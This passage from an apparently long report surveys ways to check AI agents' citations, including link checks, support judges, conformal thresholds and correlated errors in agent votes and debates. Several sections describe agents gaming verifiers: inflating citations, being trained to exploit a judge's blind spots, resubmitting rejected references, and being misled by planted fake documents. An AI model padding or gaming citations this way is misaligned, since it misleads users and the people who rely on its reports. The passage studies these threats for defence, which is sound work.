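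The other 89% of the unknown addresses led to real pages, although some of those pages blocked automated visitors. If unresolved citations get no credit, as advocates of checking recommend, an agent would lose credit for about 9% to 18% of its addresses even though the pages exist.

A working link does not prove that the cited work exists, so a checker of academic references has to compare the details. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that extracts a reference's title, authors, venue, year and identifier. The tool first looks for a close match among references it has already verified, then searches the web, and consults scholarly databases if it still has no match. A language model compares the details with what the searches find. The tool counts a reference as fake if any detail is wrong, with some allowance for preprints later published in journals. This is stricter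 than Naboulsi's definition, which treats a wrong year as a clerical error.

On references from real manuscripts and scholarly records, CiteAudit caught 444 of 467 fakes (95%) and wrongly flagged 149 of 2,889 genuine references (5%). Because genuine references far outnumbered fakes, they made up a quarter of everything it flagged.

General-purpose models did much worse on the same references. GPT-5.2 missed 101 of the fakes and flagged 1,379 of the genuine references, nearly half of them. It flagged none of the 3,586 genuine references in an easier test, whose fakes were altered real entries. This difference suggests that a perfect score on tidy references is weak evidence of how well a model will handle messy ones, although Shi and colleagues describe the two sets of results as consistent. They also noticed that models did not reliably search the web even when told to.

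*Source or It Didn't Happen* (Li, Lin and Ma, 2026) presents a similar tool, CiteTracer, which adds a third verdict, "potential", to "real" and "hallucinated". It gives this verdict when the evidence is inconclusive, for example because the reference gives an author's nickname or a page number that no database records. CiteTracer starts with evidence that takes few resources to gather and stops as soon as it can confirm that a reference is real. An ordinary program compares the details, and language models handle only the cases the program cannot resolve.

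The main test on real-world fakes used 957 references from papers that two conferences had rejected for fabricated citations. CiteTracer marked 929 as "hallucinated" and 28 as "potential", so none passed as real. These fakes may have been easier than average to catch, because the conference organizers had already noticed them. But CiteTracer also accepted only 2 of 1,156 artificial fakes that each had a single wrong detail.

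Of 1,023 genuine references, CiteTracer marked 34 as "hallucinated" and 24 as "potential". An agent that earned credit only for "real" verdicts would therefore get no credit for 5.7% of its genuine references. When CiteTracer read the references from PDF files, it marked 69 of 1,015 as "hallucinated".

CiteTracer gave all 271 uncertain references the third verdict, "potential", while GPT-5.5 called 174 of them hallucinated. But CiteTracer also automatically gives that verdict to every blog, forum post and code repository, so it would be of little use for agents that mostly cite ordinary web pages.

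### Fixed rules about sources

A program can score a reference by fixed rules without looking it up. Ancestor, an experimental system, starts every citation at 100 points and subtracts points for things like an old publication date, a suspicious web domain or wording typical of conspiracy theories. It rejects citations that score below a threshold.

In one simulation, Ancestor received about 48 genuine citations and 52 fabricated ones. It rejected 19, all of them fabricated. The other 33 fabricated citations passed, including health claims with no obviously suspicious domain or telltale words.

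A rejection by these rules was strong evidence that a citation was bad, but acceptance was only weak evidence that it was good. Of the 81 citations that Ancestor accepted, 41% were fabricated, compared with 52% before the check. Real fabrications would probably be harder to catch, because those in the simulation were deliberately conspicuous. An agent that knew the rules could also avoid the words and domains that trigger them. Because such rules take little computation, they make sense as a first filter, provided that citations gain no weight by passing it.

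### Checking that the source supports the claim

Checking that a source exists catches few of the bad citations that current search agents produce. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026, *Cited but Not Verified*) tested whether each link worked, whether the page was relevant, and whether it supported the facts in the claim. For the eleven commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were relevant, but only 39% to 77% of citations supported the facts in the claim. For GPT-5.4, every link worked but only 47.7% of citations had this support.

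Longer searches widened this gap. When Onweller and colleagues raised GPT-5.4's limit from 2 tool calls to 150, the share of its citations that supported their claims fell from 79% to 17%. Claude Opus 4.6's share fell from 80% to 58%. The shares with working links and relevant sources stayed above 92%, so a check of only those two features would have missed the decline.

Some of the failures may be checking errors. The relevance check covered only 5,000 characters of each page, and if the support check did too, it would have missed facts further down. The software also applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the passage, although it may have belonged only to the last one.

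Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, tested automated citation judges. They inserted errors into about 60% of the claims in a long report on 25 topics. For example, one altered claim described the Taylor series, a standard tool in calculus, as a finite sum, although the textbook it cited defines the series as infinite. The report yielded 624 claim-source pairs. Six language models proposed verdicts for the answer key, and a person reviewed all of them. Only 115 of the claims were supported.

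Eight LLM judges assessed every pair. On average they caught about 86% of the subtlest edits, such as crediting the wrong person, and nearly 100% of claims that reversed the truth. The more common mistake was rejecting good citations, which individual judges did 18% to 47% of the time.

Two of the judges had similar overall scores but made different mistakes. GPT-5.4-mini rejected 18% of the good citations, and its other scores imply that it accepted about 14% of the bad ones. GPT-OSS-120B rejected 47% of the good ones and accepted about 2% of the bad ones. The stricter judge would be better at stopping padded answers, but it would take away nearly half of an honest agent's bonus.

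These results come from a single report, and two of the eight judges had also helped set the correct verdicts. The inserted errors were not designed to fool any particular judge, so an agent that knew how a judge worked might fool it more often.

### Why judges disagree

*Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested five automatic verifiers on 208 scientific claims that people had already labeled. The verifiers ranged from very lenient to very strict.

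| Verifier | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 90% | 54% |
| OpenScholar's checker | 50% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 92% |
| RAGAS | 30% | 96% |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 25% | 97% |

Goo and colleagues then ran the verifiers on answers from AI systems that summarize scientific papers. For the same answers, the share of citations judged unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%, depending on the verifier. Much of the difference came from strict verifiers rejecting good citations. Published failure rates are therefore hard to compare when studies used different verifiers, as Seo and colleagues and Venkit and colleagues did. Goo and colleagues also warn that showing a verifier only the beginning of a source can make the failure rate look several times higher.

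The verifiers mostly agreed on which citations had support, but not on which ones lacked it. When one flagged a citation, another accepted it 60% to 80% of the time. A majority vote would not solve this, because the result would still depend on how strict each verifier was.

### A guaranteed catch rate

Goo and colleagues' solution is to adjust the verifier's threshold until it catches a chosen share of bad citations. Their method, conformal prediction, works with any verifier that gives each citation a score between 0 (no support) and 1 (full support):

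1. Collect n citations that people have labeled as unsupported, and have the verifier score them.
2. Choose α, the share of bad citations that the system can tolerate missing.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position k, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. Flag every new citation that scores no higher than this.

With 99 labeled citations and α = 0.1, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90. If a new bad citation resembles the labeled ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. In 90 of those places it scores no higher than the threshold, so the system has at least a 90% chance of catching it. This holds even for a poor verifier, although a poor one will flag more good citations.

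When the new citations came from the same collection as the labeled ones, the method caught the intended 90%, 94% and 98% of the bad ones. Those bad citations were easy to spot because Goo and colleagues had made them by pairing each answer with an unrelated passage from the same paper. The verifier gave them an average score of 0.20, compared with 0.50 for unsupported claims that people had labeled in another collection. In that second collection, the threshold meant to catch 90% caught only 37%. Resetting the threshold with harder examples restores the guarantee, but more good citations then need review.

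Deliberate gaming would undermine the guarantee more directly. An agent tuned to raise its verifier scores would produce bad citations that score high, unlike the labeled examples. Goo and colleagues leave this case to future work, so for now their method protects better against accidental errors than against deliberate citation inflation.

They also tried to repair failed citations instead of just rejecting them, by searching the passages the agent already had for one that supports the claim. In a test where such a passage existed, a simple word search ranked it first 69% of the time. In real answers, though, most of the flagged claims had no supporting passage. Repair would therefore help when an agent cites the wrong passage, but not when it makes the claim up.

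### Searching again for evidence

A support check compares a claim with its source and can't tell whether the source is right. The checker in the benchmark *CompareDR* (2026) decides whether the cited source supports the claim, using only that source, and separately whether all the available evidence does. A true claim attached to the wrong page fails the first test and passes the second. In a vote, the citation would add no weight, but the answer could still gain weight from the evidence the checker found.

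In *Plato's Cave*, Kunzler Maldaner, Valle and colleagues built a system that assesses whole research papers rather than agents' answers. A language model breaks the paper into as many as 16 parts, such as hypotheses, methods, results and conclusions, and records which parts depend on which. Agents then run a new web search for each part and score it from 0 to 1 on six qualities, including the credibility of the sources they find and the strength of the evidence.

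Trust then passes along the chain of dependence. Each part passes on

contribution = tᵅ × C

where t is its own trust, C is the strength of its link to the part that depends on it, and α is a setting that controls how heavily low trust counts. If α is 1, a result with a trust of 0.5 and a link of 0.8 contributes only 0.4 to the conclusion that rests on it. The system combines the contributions, for example by taking the lowest or the average, and adjusts the conclusion's own score accordingly. A well-written conclusion that rests on a dubious experiment should therefore score poorly.

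Kunzler Maldaner and colleagues tested the system on 104 papers labeled good, neutral or bad in their spreadsheet. Given one good paper and one bad one, the system scored the good one higher about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They chose the system's settings using the same papers, so it would probably do worse on new ones. They did not compare it with a simpler method. A vote would need accurate scores for individual claims, but the labels apply to whole papers, so the test doesn't show whether those scores were right.

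A checker that runs a new search can also find the same planted page that misled the agent. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) added fake documents to the material that the research agent DeerFlow could search. DeerFlow adopted the false conclusion in 60% to 76% of its reports, depending on the model. A second agent, which ran on the same model and searched the same material, including the fakes, then checked each finished report claim by claim with new searches. This reduced the rate to between 20% and 58%.

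The models could recognize the fakes in other circumstances. Before the experiment, five models with web search judged every document to be misleading, partly because the researchers revised or dropped any that did not get a unanimous verdict. The fakes were also never on the open web, so the models' searches could not return other fakes that seemed to confirm them. A new search is therefore likely to work best when it uses material the agent did not use. Zhu and colleagues did not test such a search.

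### When one check relies on another

A complete system would run several of these checks in sequence. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that no current benchmark tests the whole chain, from claim to citation to passage to the reliability of the source. Multiplying the error rates of the separate checks to estimate the error rate of the whole chain could be badly misleading, because a mistake in one check can cause a mistake in the next.

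In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) asked LLM judges whether answers cited technical standards that newer ones had replaced. The judges saw the titles, dates and summaries of both the old and new standards. In some runs, they also received a record of replacements, but the researchers had removed half its entries so that it listed 24 of the replaced standards as still in force. The table shows how many of those 24 outdated citations each judge caught.

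| Judge | Documents only | Documents and incomplete record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

All four judges did better on these citations without the record. Warning them that the record was incomplete helped every judge except Gemma recover most of the bad citations it had missed, but it also brought back false alarms. A support judge might defer in the same way to a note that a citation had already passed an existence check, so a system could withhold the results of earlier checks from the judge.

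### An example with 100 citations

Suppose agents submit 100 citations, of which 30 are bad. An automated check catches 80% of the bad ones and wrongly rejects 10% of the good ones. It accepts 70 × 0.9 = 63 good citations and 30 × 0.2 = 6 bad ones, so the share of bad citations falls from 30% to 6 in 69, or 8.7%.

The table applies the measured error rates of four checks to the same 100 citations. Each row assumes that all 30 bad citations are the kind its check looks for, so the rows do not show which check is best overall.

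| Check | Good accepted | Bad accepted | Share of accepted that is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical check | 63 | 6 | 8.7% |
| Ancestor's rules | 70 | 19 | 21% |
| CiteAudit | 66 | 1.5 | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, judging support | 57 | 4.2 | 6.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, judging support | 37 | 0.7 | 1.9% |

The result also depends on how many bad citations the agents submit. If 60 of the 100 citations were bad, the hypothetical check would accept 36 good and 12 bad ones, so 25% of the accepted citations would be bad. A check that seems adequate in ordinary use can therefore accept many more bad citations from an agent that pads its answers.

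### What happens when agents can try again

The 8.7% figure assumes that an agent can submit each citation only once. Suppose instead that it can replace or reword a rejected citation and resubmit it, and that each bad attempt has a 20% chance of passing. The agent then needs an average of 1/0.2 = 5 attempts to get a bad citation accepted, and its chance of succeeding within n attempts is 1 − 0.8ⁿ.

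| Attempts allowed | Good accepted | Bad accepted | Share of accepted that is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.0 | 6.0 | 8.7% |
| 2 | 69.3 | 10.8 | 13.5% |
| 3 | 69.9 | 14.6 | 17.3% |
| 5 | 70.0 | 20.2 | 22.4% |
| 10 | 70.0 | 26.8 | 27.7% |
| No limit | 70.0 | 30.0 | 30.0% |

With no limit on attempts, the check only causes delay. A second attempt helps honest agents by recovering 6.3 good citations, but it also lets in 4.8 bad ones. It is worth allowing if a bad citation does less than about 1.3 times as much harm as a good one does good. A third attempt is hard to justify because it recovers only 0.6 good citations and lets in 3.8 bad ones.

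Real checks may not give an agent a new 20% chance on each attempt. Software such as urlhealth will usually return the same result for the same dead address. When Rao and colleagues gave urlhealth to a weaker model, gpt-5-nano, the model kept proposing addresses that the tool had flagged, sometimes for up to 14 rounds, and its final answers still contained 48 invented addresses. A more capable agent could replace each invented address with a working page on the same topic and pass the existence check on the second attempt. If the page did not support the claim, the invented reference would have become a misread source. Rao and colleagues did not test whether the replacement pages supported the claims.

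An agent might also do better than 20% by learning from each rejection. A system can make this harder by keeping its verdicts secret until the vote is over, or by counting rejected attempts against the agent's bonus. Neither measure works if the agent's developer can run the same check privately. The code for urlhealth, CiteAudit and CiteTracer is public, as is Goo and colleagues' verifier. A developer could test hundreds of citations and submit only those that passed, and the system would record one attempt for each.

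Private testing would be less useful if the system chose a judge at random from several and did not reveal which. Because verifiers often disagree about what to flag, a citation selected because it passes one might fail another. Requiring two judges to approve each citation would also help. If both had the error rates in the example and erred independently, a bad citation would have a 4% chance of passing, and getting one through would take 25 attempts on average. But a good citation's chance of passing would also fall, from 90% to 81%.

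Training can have the same effect as a very large number of attempts. Leung and colleagues studied judges partly because developers want to use the judges' verdicts as rewards when training models to cite sources. If a judge accepts a certain kind of bad citation, training could teach the model to produce more of them. The judge's error rate before training would then be a poor guide to how well it catches the trained model's bad citations.

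### What the checks cost

Checking a URL with urlhealth takes one or two web requests and no language model. CiteAudit takes about 11 seconds to check ten references, so a report with 100 would take about two minutes. CiteTracer may query eight scholarly databases at once for a single reference. Li and colleagues name this as its main limitation because databases restrict how many requests they accept, so a busy system could miss evidence.

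A more expensive support judge isn't necessarily more accurate. The most expensive judge that Leung and colleagues tested, Claude Opus 4.6, cost 49 times as much per decision as the cheapest, GPT-OSS-120B, but their overall scores for support differed by no more than the margin of error. GPT-5-mini, the third cheapest, was the best at judging whether a source was relevant. Goo and colleagues chose a small model that runs on one graphics processor because it separated good citations from bad about as well as GPT-4o.

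New searches take by far the longest. *Plato's Cave* needed about 65 minutes and 15 cents for a typical paper, though much of that time went into analyzing each paper eight times. The price is low, but few users would wait an hour for a vote. A system could run the faster checks on every citation and save new searches for the claims on which the agents disagree.

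## Whether more agents correct a bad citation or repeat it

Suppose an agent wrongly accepts one in five false claims, so the system asks a second agent with the same error rate. If the two err independently, both accept the same false claim 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. If the second agent makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, both accept it 20% of the time, and the second agent's agreement provides no additional evidence.

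Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the cases in between. If two agents accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their error correlation is ρ, both accept the same false claim with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two agents each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.6, the chance that both accept a given false claim is 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 13.6%. Suppose also that half of all claims are true and that the agents wrongly reject true claims at the same rate and with the same correlation. A claim that one agent accepts then has an 80% chance of being true. If both accept it, the chance rises to 94% when their errors are independent, but only to 84% when the correlation is 0.6.

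Many designers try to reduce the correlation by mixing models from different developers. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open models and five sets of true and false claims, reading each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second way of reading the verdicts, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Adding a different model helps little if that model makes more mistakes. Better models may not solve the problem either, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when models are wrong, the more accurate ones agree with each other more often.

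A system can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. For example, it can ask two agents whether 61 is smaller than 72 and, separately, whether 61 is larger than 72. If both agents say yes to both questions, they must have made the same mistake. But if both say no to the first question and yes to the second, their answers are wrong but consistent, and the system can't detect the error this way.

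### The effective number of agents

For larger groups, there is a simple estimate of how many independent agents a correlated group is worth. Suppose n agents each estimate a number with variance σ², and every pair has an error correlation of ρ. As *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) derives for agents' answers, the variance of their average is

(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The average of m independent agents would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of agents:

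n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Seven agents with a correlation of 0.6 count as 7 / (1 + 6 × 0.6) = 7/4.6, or about 1.5 agents. Adding more agents can never raise the effective number above 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation.

| Agents | Effective number if ρ = 0 | If ρ = 0.2 | If ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 7 | 7 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 20 | 4.2 | 1.6 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 5 | 1.7 |

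In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine LLM judges from seven model families. The judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their average error correlation was 0.391, so the nine were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% for a simulated panel with the same error patterns but independent mistakes. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong about one time in eleven. Some of these errors may reflect ambiguous questions, because the right answer was the majority view of 100 people and Kohli deliberately included many sentences on which people disagreed.

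Kohli also tried weighting the judges by their known accuracy and using a standard statistical method for combining unreliable raters. Across four sets of questions, these methods recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation. Weights cannot recover information that none of the judges has. An evidence score might help more if the agents search separately, as they did in Kook and colleagues' experiments.

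### Why the formula is only a guide for votes

The effective number is exact for averages when every pair of agents has the same correlation. A vote is different because it depends only on which side of the threshold the count falls. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) illustrates this with agents that sometimes all copy one answer and otherwise decide independently. If each agent answers a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, and all of them copy one answer in 60% of cases, the correlation is 0.6. A majority of seven independent agents would be right 87.4% of the time, so this group is right 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 87.4%, or about 77%, of the time. With unlimited agents, the figure rises to 82%, although the effective number barely changes.

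Adding more agents never removes the remaining 18% of errors. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) proves that a similar limit exists under another model of correlated errors. It also finds that unanimous approval can be weaker evidence than it looks if agents' votes are more correlated on bad proposals than on good ones. This might happen when a planted page misleads every agent.

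A vote can also be less accurate than the correlations suggest. Imagine two groups of three agents, each answering four yes-or-no questions. In both groups, every agent is wrong twice and every pair is wrong together once, so the pairwise correlations between errors are all zero.

| Question | Agents that are wrong in the first group | Agents that are wrong in the second group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | All three |
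| 2 | 1 and 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 and 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 and 3 | 1 |

A majority vote gets one question right in the first group and three in the second. The correlations between pairs therefore don't determine how well a vote will do.

Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often all the models fail together. Chen gave 67 models 330 mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on the same 17 (5.2%), so no weighted vote among them could have been right on those problems. A statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that all of them would fail on only 2.3%.

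### Three agents settling prediction markets

A prediction market sells contracts that pay out if a certain event happens, so someone has to decide afterwards whether it did. Kota (2026) tested three models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta on this task in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*. For each of 1,189 questions, the models received the same set of up to ten sources from a search engine, and each model answered yes or no and stated its confidence. In a separate experiment, the models also read one another's reasoning and could revise their answers before voting.

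| Method | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Best single model (DeepSeek V3) | 82.42% |
| Majority vote | 82.93% |
| Confidence-weighted vote | 83.43% |
| Vote after debate | 76.11% |

The weighted vote got about 12 more questions right than the best single model and six more than the simple majority, though the difference from the simple majority was not statistically significant. If the three agents had erred independently, a majority vote would have been right about 91% of the time. But the correlations between their errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69 and averaged 0.6, so the three agents were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

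The study took its weights from the agents' stated confidence, so it did not test citation weighting. Scoring the sources could not have shown which agent was better informed, because all three had the same ones.

Some of the shared errors came from the sources themselves. One question was whether the actor Glen Powell would host an episode in the 51st season of *Saturday Night Live*. The sources named confirmed hosts but did not mention him, so all three agents wrongly answered no. Checking the citations would not have revealed the missing information.

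### Whether the debate did the damage

Kota blames the debate's poor result on persuasion. On a hard question, an agent with the wrong answer may argue confidently enough to make another agent abandon the right one. In arithmetic, agents can check each step of an argument, but ambiguous evidence leaves more room for a persuasive mistake. The OpenAI model, whose errors were least correlated with the others', changed 26 right answers to wrong ones during the debate and 16 wrong answers to right ones.

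But persuasion accounts for very little of the drop. The agents changed only 88 of their 3,567 answers, 45 for the worse and 43 for the better. Kota's figures imply that each debating agent was right only about 75–76% of the time in the first round, before seeing the others' answers, while the same models scored 81–82% in the other experiment. When all three agreed in the first round, they were right 80.24% of the time, compared with 88.34% for unanimous answers in the vote without debate.

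The most likely cause is the first-round prompt, which was worded differently in the debate experiment. Among other changes, it told the agents that their evidence came from reputable sources. Kota did not test the effect of the wording. This debate failed to correct the agents' mistakes, but the results don't show that it caused many new ones.

### When to refer a question to people

Using three agents did little to improve the vote, but their agreement was useful for deciding which answers to trust. Kota proposes that the system settle a question automatically only if the agents are unanimous and their average confidence is high, and refer all other questions to people.

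| Agents' answers | Questions | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous, high confidence | 563 | 97.87% |
| Unanimous, lower confidence | 415 | 75.42% |
| Split two to one | 211 | 57.82% |

The rule, which requires both a unanimous vote and high confidence, would settle 47% of the questions with 97.87% accuracy. These figures imply that 114 of the majority vote's 203 errors were unanimous, so referring only split votes would miss more than half of the errors. Also requiring high confidence leaves 12 errors among the questions the system settles itself.

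Accuracy would probably be lower on new questions, because Kota set the confidence threshold using the same 1,189 questions. The rule also offers little protection if all the agents read the same misleading page and believe it. Kota suggests that if a planted source convinced only two of the three agents, the vote would split and the question would go to people, but did not test this.

### Persuasive judges' errors and stubborn debaters

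Persuasion may matter more when a judge chooses between other agents' answers. In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Agarwal and Khanna (2025) had one agent explain the right answer to a question neutrally while another argued forcefully for a popular misconception. A third copy of the same model then chose between them and rated its confidence. Each of the five small open models they tested sometimes chose the false answer with high confidence. These confident mistakes were least common when each answer was limited to about 90 to 120 words. A dishonest agent could exploit this weakness by deliberately arguing for a false answer.

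The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of persuasive language, because the false answer was always the persuasive one. Agarwal and Khanna did not test how often the judges would have chosen the same false answers if they had been worded neutrally.

Agents that have already given an answer seem much less likely to change it. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had groups of two or three recent models debate 50 opinion questions under friendly, neutral or hostile instructions. Agents reported strong agreement in 70.7% to 96.3% of replies under friendly instructions, depending on the group, and in 9.5% to 19.3% under hostile ones. Yet in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons, an agent's final choice was the same as its first. Secretly ordering one agent to oppose its partner raised the rate at which the partner changed its choice only slightly, from 6.4% in an ordinary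 debate to 7.7%.

The questions had no right answers, so Qian could not measure whether debate improved accuracy. But agents that rarely change their minds are unlikely to correct one another's bad citations. In one of the few exceptions, an agent changed its choice after another pointed out how people would normally read the question, a reading the first agent had not considered. Qian suggests giving agents different information or tools instead of telling them to disagree, but has not tested this.

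Giving agents different information also helps a vote that weighs evidence, because the agents are less likely to all rely on the same page.

### Several citations to one source

If three agents cite the same page, their agreement is good evidence of what the page says, because they are unlikely to misread it in the same way by accident. It is much weaker evidence that the page is right. A rule that gives every agent a bonus for the citation counts the same evidence three times.

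In the earlier five-agent example, each agent had a weight of 1, plus 0.5 for each credible citation. Suppose three agents support one answer by citing the same page, while two agents support another answer by citing two pages each, all different. The first answer wins with 3 × 1.5 = 4.5 against 2 × 2 = 4. If each page counts only once, the first answer gets 3 + 0.5 = 3.5 and loses.

Software can easily recognize a repeated web address, but copies of an article on different sites are harder to find. Xin Luna Dong, Laure Berti-Équille and Divesh Srivastava addressed this problem in *Integrating Conflicting Data* (2009). They reasoned that two sources with the same unusual mistake have probably copied, while a shared right answer may only mean that both are accurate.

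Suppose two sources are each right 80% of the time, and when a source answers independently and is wrong, it picks one of ten wrong answers at random. Suppose also that if one source copies from the other, it copies 80% of its answers. The table shows how likely each outcome is.

| The two sources give | If they are independent | If one copies the other | Second figure divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
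| The same right answer | 64% | 76.8% | 1.2 |
| The same wrong answer | 0.4% | 16.1% | 40 |
| Different answers | 35.6% | 7.1% | 0.2 |

A shared right answer is therefore only slight evidence of copying, while a shared mistake multiplies the odds of copying by 40. If the initial chance of copying was 10%, one shared mistake raises it to about 82%. The second source's vote is then weighted by the chance that it answered independently, which is 1 − 0.8 × 0.82, so it counts as about a third of a vote.

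Like the earlier methods for scoring sources, this one refines its estimates, including the chance of copying, in rounds. It works best when there are many possible wrong answers. A yes-or-no question has only one, so a shared mistake would multiply the odds of copying by about 4 instead of 40. The method also needs a history of answers to compare, which a newly planted page lacks.

A system could apply the same test to the agents themselves. Agents built on one model may make the same mistakes without copying from each other, and the test could not distinguish this from copying. Reducing their combined weight would still be appropriate, because their agreement is weak evidence in both cases.

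In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) address repetition in agents' reasoning. Their program, AgentAuditor, divides each agent's reasoning into steps and merges steps with nearly the same meaning. Where the agents diverge, a model compares the next few steps on each side and chooses the better-supported side. This improved accuracy by up to five percentage points over a majority vote. The model can still see how many agents took each side, and models tend to favor the larger group, so Yang and colleagues also trained it on cases where the majority was wrong. But AgentAuditor does not trace where the agents' claims came from, so a false claim from a shared source could still survive.

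### When agreement filters out invented references

Agreement is much more useful for catching invented references. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, ten models listed papers on topics in four fields without web search. The table shows how often the titles they gave matched a real work.

| How often the title appeared | Share matching a real work |
|---|---|
| Named by one model | 16.5% |
| Named by two models | 87.4% |
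| Named by three or more models | 95.6% |
| Named by a model in one of three runs | 28.6% |
| Named by a model in at least two of three runs | 88.9% |

The likely explanation is that models remember the same well-known papers but invent different fake ones. So many titles are plausible that two models rarely make up the same one. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) makes a similar point about open-ended reasoning, where voting can succeed despite correlated errors if the wrong answers are scattered enough.

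Models are more likely to make the same mistake when there are only a few possible answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. This comparison slightly understates the value of voting, since a designer wouldn't know in advance which model would do best.

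The filter for references can also discard real papers. Many of the titles that failed to match were probably real titles that a model had reproduced imperfectly. About 58% of the unmatched citations closely resembled a real work, and in a spot check of 75 such near matches, 71 were genuine. Another model is unlikely to list the same garbled title, so the filter would discard it along with the invented ones. It would also discard an obscure paper that only one model cited, even if that paper was the best evidence available.

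Agreement among agents on a title is at best a substitute for checking that the paper exists. The result may not hold for agents that search the web, since they can all find the same fake reference online.
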